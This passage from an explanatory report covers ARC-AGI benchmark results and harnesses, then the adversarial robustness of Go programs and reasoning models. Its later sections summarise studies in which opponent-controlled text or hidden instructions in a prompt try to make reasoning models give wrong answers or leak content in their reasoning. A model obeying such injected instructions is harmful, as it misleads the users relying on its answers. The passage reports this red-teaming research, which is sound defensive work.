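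With only ten variables, a program can try all 1,024 combinations. On much larger problems near the transition, writing a program helps less than it does for the Tower of Hanoi, because the program has to search for a solution too.

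## Puzzles with rules the system has not seen

Unlike the puzzles discussed so far, those in the ARC-AGI tests come without stated rules, so a solver has to discover how each one works. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs the tests and a yearly competition. There are three versions. The second and third were each released after systems had made large gains on the previous one, so the series shows whether those gains carry over to new puzzles.

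### Version 1: rules from a few examples

A version 1 task has a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then apply it to a new input. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, describes a task whose input grids contain red line segments. In the outputs, each segment has become the axis of a symmetrical light-blue diamond. The solver sees two such pairs and has to draw the diamonds on a third grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

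Each task has its own rule, and people need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry to find it. A system can test a guessed rule on the example pairs by writing a program for it, running the program on the inputs and comparing the results with the outputs. This verifier can accept a wrong rule, because several rules may fit the same examples. If the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example, "color the largest shape" and "color the leftmost shape" both pass. But it rejects most wrong rules, which makes these tasks well suited to test-time compute.

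*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version, reports progress on the first. The best score on the hidden tasks rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, although language models grew more than 10,000-fold in that time. In the 2024 competition, systems that searched or retrained themselves during the test reached 55.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with about 100 times as much compute. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53% at medium effort.

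Some of the tasks needed little reasoning. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of simple rules.

### Version 2: the same format with harder rules

ARC Prize released version 2 of ARC-AGI in March 2025. According to its *ARC-AGI-2* page, ARC Prize removed every task that entries in the 2020 contest had solved and wrote new ones to challenge reasoning models. Many of the new tasks combine several rules or change a rule depending on context. In one task, colored rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and each shape takes the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver has to infer that the rectangles are symbols rather than part of the picture.

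At medium effort, o3 scored 53.0% on version 1 of ARC-AGI and 3.0% on version 2. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper treats scores under 5% as noise, so o3 showed essentially no measurable ability on the version 2 tasks.

Part of that drop occurred because the designers chose tasks that they expected AI systems to find hard. People could still solve many of them. In ARC Prize's tests, the average participant solved 66% of the version 2 tasks they tried. Vahdati and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the average online worker solved 77% of version 1's public evaluation tasks. The two studies used different people and methods, but the difference of about 11 points is much smaller than o3's drop of 50.

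Newer models then closed most of the gap:

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 2.7 |

The gap had to shrink somewhat as version 1 scores approached 100%, but the rise from 3% to 95.8% on version 2 is real progress on those tasks.

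Little of the narrowing between version 1 and version 2 scores came from giving one model more time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that raising the model's effort from high to maximum left its version 1 score at 97.5% and lifted its version 2 score from 88.3% to 90.4%. That 2.1-point gain is two or three tasks out of 120 and could easily be chance. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that a model's gains typically flatten as its thinking time increases.

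### Version 3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the example pairs of earlier versions with small games. At each step, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to play to find out which cells form objects, what the actions do and how to win.

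One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. An agent might first learn how to move around, then discover how combat works, and later have to predict where a patrol will be. Early levels introduce these elements separately, and later ones combine them.

The scoring rewards learning quickly. ARC Prize compares an agent with the median number of actions used on each level by the people who finished. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that uses twice as many actions as that median keeps only 25% of the credit, because the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions. Later levels also count for more. If a game has six levels weighted 1 through 6, an agent that masters only the first level earns 1/21 of the credit, or about 5%.

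A version 3 score therefore depends on both how many levels a system completes and how efficiently it completes them, so it isn't the share of games the system can solve. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that completed every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as a human would score 7.8%, and an agent that completed a few levels efficiently and got stuck on the rest could get the same score.

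OpenAI estimates from the published logs of human play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier system scored below 1%, according to the news report *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, though it had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

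In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. With the second harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Once a frontier model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

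### What the two harnesses change

A reasoning model writes private working before each move. The harness ARC Prize used in July deleted that working after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the plans and guesses that had led to those moves. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest moves.

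OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing both behaviors. One setting kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaced an overlong history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Before the change, the model had used much of its compute to work out the same game again at every move.

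ARC Prize now reports two scores, one with its standard harness, which keeps only the model's saved notes, and one with what it calls the provider adapter. The adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built, which for OpenAI's models means retained working plus compaction. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, show how much this matters:

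| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the provider adapter, which kept the model's memory intact. The model did far better at low effort with its memory than at maximum effort without it. Most of the benefit of extra reasoning on the standard harness therefore probably came from making up for lost memory, since the model could learn the games with little reasoning per move when it remembered what it had already figured out.

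Higher effort doesn't always use more total compute on these puzzles either, because a model that reasons more before each move may need fewer moves. With the standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning.

### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize argues that its standard harness compares companies' models more fairly because every model gets the same minimal interface. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the model decides what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the near-perfect score to the software around Astra, since the weights were the same in both tests.

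OpenAI argues that deleting a model's private working tests it in a condition that few users would encounter, because OpenAI trains its models to keep that working, and ChatGPT and its coding tools keep it too. Chollet accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considers that acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs.

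The provider adapter gives the more relevant score for whether a system can work out rules it hasn't seen. It adds no information about the games, and it lets a model remember its thoughts between moves, as the people who set the human baseline could. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to resume from. That skill is useful, but a model could lack it and still be good at discovering rules.

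The two harnesses also rank the models differently:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's November review of Fable 5.2 put its score on the standard harness at 79%, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% in an account of the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The 81.2% is the better figure because it is more recent and is based on the official results. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with either figure. The 97.7% in ARC Prize's results table is almost certainly a provider-adapter score, since the table lists the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

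Other teams have built more elaborate harnesses, but have mostly tested them on the 25 public games. In Zeng and colleagues' system, a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. The system scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when a game's score was below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or at higher effort and kept the better result. A system facing a new game wouldn't have an official score to use in deciding when to try again.

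NVIDIA (2026) reports that its general-purpose coding agent raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% appears to be ARC Prize's score on the semi-private games, while the 100% is on the public ones, which seem to be easier. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference in difficulty can't account for most of the 70-point rise, but it means the comparison overstates the agent's effect.

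Models can also use compute to write and run code. When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that could run code, the model built its own tools for each game. For tu93, it wrote a maze solver, then a combat solver, then a program to predict the patrols, along with a script that compared its predictions with what happened on screen. The script plays the same role as the example pairs in version 1, because every move tests the agent's current theory.

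### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition limits how much compute an entry can use. *ARCANA* (2026) describes the 2026 limits for version 2 as 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 chips, with no internet access. Spread over 120 tasks, that is at most 24 minutes of one chip's time per task. Entrants can't send the tasks to a commercial model, so they must use models that fit on those chips.

Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private version 2 tasks. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize. The team Tufa Labs won on version 3 with 72.56%, and the Grand Prize for that version remains unclaimed.

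*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which runs a compressed version of an open-weight Qwen model with 176 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-2, several independent agents write and test programs for a task's rule, then another stage inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

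On version 3, Frieder's system tries a few actions at a time to test ideas about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it can read later. These files serve much the same purpose as the memory features in the provider adapter. The system doesn't train its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one larger chip and nine hours.

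The rise from 24% to 91% in one year must have come mostly from better starting models and more effective use of compute, rather than from more test-time compute. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous competition, puts the earlier winner's compute cost at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a budget of $50 for 120 tasks for competition entries, or about $0.42 per task. Even if chips had become much cheaper, the newer entries could have used only a few times as much compute.

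This weakens an argument in a survey by Vahdati and colleagues. In early 2026, expensive frontier models were doing well on version 2, while the best competition entry had scored only 24%. Vahdati and colleagues ask whether the field was closing the reasoning gap or "merely masking it with scale". By December, entries running on four modest chips had closed most of the gap with the frontier models, so heavy computation wasn't essential, at least for systems built for these tasks.

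### Did developers train for the format?

The simplest optimistic explanation for these scores is that reasoning models learned a general skill and extra compute let them apply it to new rules. A skeptical explanation is that developers trained their models on each format once it was public. A model could then get good at grid puzzles, and later at small games, without getting much better at unfamiliar rules in general.

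Hidden test sets guard against the simplest skeptical explanation, that models memorize the answers, but how well they do so depends on who has seen the tasks. The 100 private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same through four competitions. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper estimates that those competitions disclosed about 10,000 scores, and each score gave entrants a little information about which changes to their systems had helped.

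For version 2, ARC Prize made public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each and used human testing to match their difficulty. It expects a system's scores on the three sets to differ by less than one point unless the system has overfitted to one of them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending those tasks to the companies' servers, but it has never sent the private tasks to anyone outside. Chen's 91.25% is therefore the best evidence that systems can solve version 2 tasks they haven't seen. Picking the best of thousands of entries inflates the winning score a little, but by far less than 67 points.

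However, models can still know the format of the tasks when the tasks themselves are hidden. In the prompts that language models receive, digits stand for the colors of the cells. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's December 2025 analysis, reports that models used the correct colors for the digits without being told which digit stood for which color. They must have learned this from ARC material in their training data.

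That is much weaker evidence than finding the test tasks in the data. ARC Prize publishes 1,000 training tasks for version 2 and encourages people to train on them, so a model can learn the color code without breaking any rule. But the format was no longer new to those models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) states the skeptical conclusion in its title.

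Very small models provide stronger evidence that training on the format is enough to solve part of the test. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard in 2026. The model is thousands of times smaller than the leading ones and can't have learned much about anything else, yet it beat the previous year's winning score. Vahdati and colleagues describe a model with 7 million parameters that reached 45% on version 1. They also report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on version 2.

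Another way to look for training on version 2 is to compare an older and a newer model that score about the same on version 1. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 53.5% on version 1, almost the same as o3 at medium effort. On version 2 it scored 10.3%, while o3 scored 3.0%. If both scores are based on 120 tasks, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. You would expect this difference if developers had trained on version 2's published tasks, but a newer model could also be better at combining rules for other reasons, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

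### What carried over from version 2 to version 3

Version 3 gives a harder test of the optimistic explanation, because knowing how grid tasks work doesn't tell a model how to play a game. Several models that do well on version 2 still do very badly on version 3:

| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
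| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are only about two points apart on version 2, but 70 points apart on version 3. A version 2 score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will learn a new game. Some of the version 3 gap may come from memory settings, since ARC Prize's table combines scores from different harnesses. The squared penalty for extra actions also exaggerates differences, but these two factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

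The initial drop on version 3 is also partly an artifact. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 but 7.8% on version 3, which looked like a near-total failure to generalize. When OpenAI let it keep its working, it scored 38.3% on the public games, not far below the company's estimate for the average human tester. Most of the model's apparent reasoning failure was a memory failure, though a large gap remained.

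OpenAI's change of settings is useful evidence because it didn't change the model's weights. Training for the format therefore can't explain the difference between 13.3% and 38.3%, although OpenAI could have trained the model on version 3's public games beforehand. Astra's 99.9% is harder to interpret because OpenAI released it about five months after version 3 launched, which left time to train on similar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who calls Astra "a meaningful step change" in solving new environments. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize similarly credited Opus 5's earlier jump to stronger logical reasoning.

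Both explanations seem partly right. Systems can now find rules they have never seen, in tasks that only ARC Prize has had access to, so they have learned more than a collection of answers. But scores on each version have depended much more on which model was used, and on what information it could retain, than on how long it reasoned. o3 gained 12 points on version 1 from about 100 times the compute, and a later release of the model scored close to zero on version 2. Later models with different training scored much higher on version 2.

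### Faster recoveries

Scores on each version started very low and then rose, more quickly with each new version. Version 1 was about five years old when o3's preview reached 88%. On version 2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% within a year. On version 3, the best verified score rose from about 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months.

Either explanation could account for this speed. Models may learn each new format more easily because of general progress, or because developers have become quicker at producing training problems for it. The recoveries also happened in a restricted setting. ARC Prize points out that version 3's games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and definite goals, and that high scores on them don't prove general intelligence. A real task might have rules that change without warning, or no clear way to tell whether the solver has succeeded.

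According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones. The most informative scores will be from the first few days, for models whose training ended before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the format. A low score wouldn't be enough to show that models can't generalize, because ARC Prize designs its tasks to be hard for current AI. Comparing human scores on the same tasks, and testing each model at several compute budgets with its memory intact, would help show how much of a low score is due to poor generalization and how much to this design.

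## Opponents that search for weaknesses

ARC Prize writes tasks that it expects to be hard for AI systems in general. An opponent with access to a particular system can target that system's weaknesses more precisely by trying thousands of inputs, seeing which ones cause failures, and looking for more like them.

This kind of search is a practical way to estimate robust accuracy when there are too many permitted changes to test them all. The estimate may be too high, because the opponent can stop before it finds a failure, but it won't be too low if the failures it counts are valid. The result depends on how much compute both the system and the opponent use.

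### A Go program that loses to a weak player

The best-known case comes from the board game Go and predates reasoning models. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it uses the network to search possible continuations. Its test-time compute is the amount of search, counted in "visits", and it is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

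Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

More search helped KataGo beat the adversary, but its win rate rose slowly. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. About 2,400 times as much search therefore raised KataGo's win rate from roughly 3% to 28%. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

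This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before losing the ring. If the network misjudges every position along the way, examining more of them repeats the error. More search helps mainly when it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

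### Retraining and new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring was forming. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. For one defense, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives results for adversaries trained to beat each program. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

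| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

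The vision transformer is weaker than KataGo and needs about 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time. A new adversary then won 42% of games against it, using only 26% as much training compute as KataGo. Testing KataGo only against the old adversaries would have suggested that the defense worked.

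Most of the new adversaries still won by capturing a ring, but they varied its size or the stones inside it. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, described two of the variants as the same cyclic attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, people see only subtle differences between the variants and find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had trained on many examples of the ring but had not learned the general lesson that amateurs learn from a few.

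Retraining seems to have made search more useful. Giving the December 2023 version 16 times as much search cut its adversary's win rate by 38 points, while giving the 2022 version 2,400 times as much cut its adversary's win rate by 25 points. The adversaries differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that extra compute helps more on positions that resemble the training data. A later adversary still won more than half its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

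### Misleading text in mathematics problems

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They gave the models sums and problems from the MATH benchmark, along with a block of text that an opponent controlled. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore the block. The opponent tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

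Stronger interference succeeded more often, but at any given strength its success rate tended toward zero as the models reasoned longer. OpenAI hadn't trained the models to resist this interference.

As compute increased, the opponent's success rate sometimes rose before it fell. When the goal was to make the model answer with seven times the correct answer, the interference failed at very low compute, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think that at the lowest compute levels the models did too little reasoning to carry out the opponent's request. Comparing only those levels could therefore suggest that reasoning makes models less robust.

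These results cover a narrow kind of robustness. The opponent didn't change the mathematics, and the prompt specified exactly which text to ignore, so the model only had to follow a clear rule while solving a problem it could already solve. The plots also appear to group responses by the amount of compute used, not the amount requested. If a model tends to write more when it detects the interference, that would account for part of the trend.

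Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the opponent's success on tasks with ambiguous rules, where even human graders often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable. The researchers blame the unclear rules more than the models' reasoning. That is plausible, because longer reasoning won't settle a case that the rules leave open.

### When the opponent can read the reasoning

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the length of reasoning more directly. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. In one task, the model had to follow a main instruction and ignore an unrelated one hidden in the data.

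When only the final answer counted, more reasoning usually helped. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The prompt had warned the models not to follow other instructions, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to longer reasoning, which gave the models more chance to notice and apply that warning.

The result reversed when they assumed the opponent could read the reasoning and counted any unwanted content in it as a failure. By this measure, the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from about 90% to below 20% as its budget grew.

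If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something the opponent wants, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000, by the same arithmetic as pass@k. Longer reasoning can't lower this chance, because later tokens don't erase what the opponent has already read.

The first measure is more relevant to someone who wants a mathematics problem solved, because they care about the final answer. A model might consider a misleading instruction, reject it and answer correctly. Wu and colleagues also caution that failures in the reasoning don't necessarily create a practical risk. These failures matter more when the reasoning contains secrets, or when an agent uses tools while reasoning, since it may act on a bad intermediate step before correcting it.

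### Does the input need familiar parts?

Extra reasoning helped much less against altered images than against misleading text. An o1 model that could process images misclassified 46% of a set of photos that opponents had altered slightly to mislead image models, and 39% with the most reasoning tested.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute protects a model more when the parts of the altered input resemble its training data. A model that recognizes the parts can work out how they fit together even when the combination is new, but if it can't make out what is in a picture, it has nothing reliable to reason about, however long it reasons.

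The test used 200 altered photos and their original versions. Each model classified every photo twice, once immediately and once after writing up to 500 tokens of reasoning. FARE and Delta2 are versions of LLaVA trained on altered images to make them more robust, and Delta2 had much more of this training.

| Model | Originals, immediate → reasoned | Altered, immediate → reasoned | Gap, immediate → reasoned (points) |
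|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 44.0 → 49.5 |

The two larger models had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy isn't comparable with that of the other three.

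Reasoning widened the robustness gap by about five points for each of the three models without special training, and left it almost unchanged for the two strengthened ones. Five points is only ten photos, so one model's result would prove little, but the results for all five models fit the hypothesis. McDonald and colleagues emphasize that only the strengthened models gained a statistically significant amount on altered photos, but LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points isn't clearly different from FARE's 9.5, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

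A more direct test used InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with a separate vision encoder that turns images into numbers for the language model. The researchers briefly trained the encoder on altered images, then compared the model with and without this training as they increased its reasoning to thousands of tokens. The extra reasoning significantly improved accuracy on altered photos only when the encoder had received this training.

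One of the photos showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the strengthened model mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer. This test is more convincing than the comparison between models because the researchers changed only how the model processes images.

They also measured how many steps an opponent needed. The defense in this experiment was to repeat an instruction in the prompt, which uses more compute without adding reasoning. With the largest image changes they allowed, five repetitions raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original LLaVA.

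The hypothesis is similar to Javanmard and colleagues' theorem, in which extra reasoning steps help only with skills that training covered well enough. It also fits the finding that search helped KataGo more after retraining. Familiar parts may be necessary for compute to help, but Go shows that they aren't always enough. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on many ring positions, yet it still lost most of its games to a new variant when playing at 65,536 visits.

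It is also hard to say in advance which parts count as familiar. McDonald and colleagues measure familiarity by the amount of training on altered images, but this measure has no obvious equivalent for a reworded mathematics problem. Most of their models were also small. The hypothesis would be more useful if researchers could measure familiarity first, then use it to predict which text problems extra reasoning will fix.

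### Searching for hard problems

An opponent can also search for problems that are hard in themselves, without misleading text or altered images. Like any method that builds a problem set from a model's failures, this search needs a way to reject invalid problems.

Validity is easiest to guarantee for formal puzzles. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, searched for puzzles that slow down conventional solving programs, not language models. One kind of puzzle was the 3-SAT problem described earlier, with 200 dishes and 1,000 guests. An optimizer generated a puzzle, measured how long the solvers took, and used that time to choose another that might take them longer. Every puzzle was well-formed, and the solvers prove their answers, so there was no need for a separate answer key that could contain errors.

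The hardest 3-SAT puzzle the optimizer found took the fastest of three solvers 12 seconds, 26 times as long as the hardest puzzle from an equally large random search. For a factory-scheduling problem, the ratio was 53. When the optimizer could also choose the number of clauses, its hardest puzzle had about 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the phase transition at 4.267, although the optimizer received only running times.

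But a puzzle that is hard for one solver can be easy for another. A fourth program, which the search hadn't targeted, solved the 12-second puzzle in 0.63 seconds. Luck also explained some of the apparent difficulty, as in the selection trap. One route-planning puzzle took about 10 seconds with the random seeds used in the search, but 1.3 seconds with new ones.

These solvers are exact, so unlike language models, they are guaranteed to stay accurate on hard puzzles, though they take longer. On the scheduling problem, the targeted solver took about four minutes but still proved that its answer was the best one every time.

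### Harder programming problems

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a search for programming problems that are hard for language models. The search starts with a problem that the models already solve and changes the reference solution so that it needs a better algorithm. It then writes a new problem statement and matching tests. This order helps because a running program determines the correct outputs before the problem statement is written.

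The system checks each new problem by comparing the reference solution's answers with those from a slow brute-force program written from the statement alone, and with example outputs that a language model predicts from the statement. If the answers disagree, the system tries up to three times to repair the problem and discards it if the repairs fail. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.7 judged about 90% to 98% of the accepted problems valid, depending on the model that wrote them. The figure was 79% when the statement was written first.

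The average accuracy of eight models fell from 87.0% to 45.7% on the new versions of hard problems, and from 96.5% to 69.6% on the new versions of medium ones. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, dropped from 97.1% to 62.3% on the hard set.

Most of the added difficulty in the hard set is real. The search kept problems that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, so the selection trap could explain some of the drop in scores. But those two models fell by an average of 42 points on the hard set, and the other six, which had no part in the selection, fell by 41.

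The models' lower scores on the new problems aren't necessarily a sign of brittle reasoning, however, because the new problems are much harder. Competitive programmers who didn't know which problems were new rated the originals at around 1100 on the difficulty scale of Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the new ones at around 2100, so people would also solve far fewer of the new ones. The scores show that the models hadn't mastered the harder algorithms these problems require, but not that they failed to apply methods they already knew.

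### Rewrites that keep the answer

*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) kept the correct answer fixed and searched for harder versions of the input. The questions covered company finances, medical research and contracts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 11 variants in each of four rounds, and the variant that caused the most errors became the starting point for the next round.

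Model judges rejected variants that lost necessary evidence or looked unrealistic, and a separate check made sure the benchmark could still run them. The search lowered the accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models by an average of 22.7%, and the largest model lost about as much as the smallest. A single rewrite under the same checks had almost no effect on average.

These validity checks are weaker than *BenchEvolver*'s because no program can confirm that a rewritten contract still supports the same conclusion. Human reviewers accepted 39 of 40 rewrites as correct, including 19 of the 20 that the model judges had rejected. Either the judges were too strict or the reviewers weren't reading closely enough. On 21 other finance questions, where the researchers had agreed on the right verdict, the judges matched it 86% of the time.

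The selection trap may also have inflated the drop, because the search scored each variant on ten responses and kept the ones with the lowest scores. If a model had a 90% chance of answering any variant correctly, it would still have a 96% chance of scoring 70% or lower on at least one of 44 variants.

### Would more reasoning recover the lost accuracy?

Neither search for hard language-model problems shows whether more test-time compute helps. Kumaran and colleagues turned reasoning off in all the models they tested, and they leave open whether it would help. *BenchEvolver* reports each model at one reasoning setting (medium effort for the GPT models), with a ten-minute limit per request. Higher effort could plausibly recover part of a 41-point drop, but nobody has measured how much.

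More training did recover some accuracy. *BenchEvolver* used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on problems that the model itself had made harder. On a separate set of evolved problems, written by a Gemini model, its accuracy rose from 30.5% before training to a peak of 38.2% during training. Training on the original problems raised it only to 33.7%. As with KataGo, though, testing whether the retrained model is robust would require searching for new failures in it.

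Rerunning the evolved problems at high effort would show whether extra reasoning fixes failures found at lower effort, but it would probably overstate the model's robustness, because the search targeted the model at lower effort. A fairer test would repeat the search against the model at high effort. The opponent would then need more compute too, since every attempt has to run the slower model. When Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against the nine-round version of KataGo, quadrupling KataGo's search to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train the adversary.

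## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

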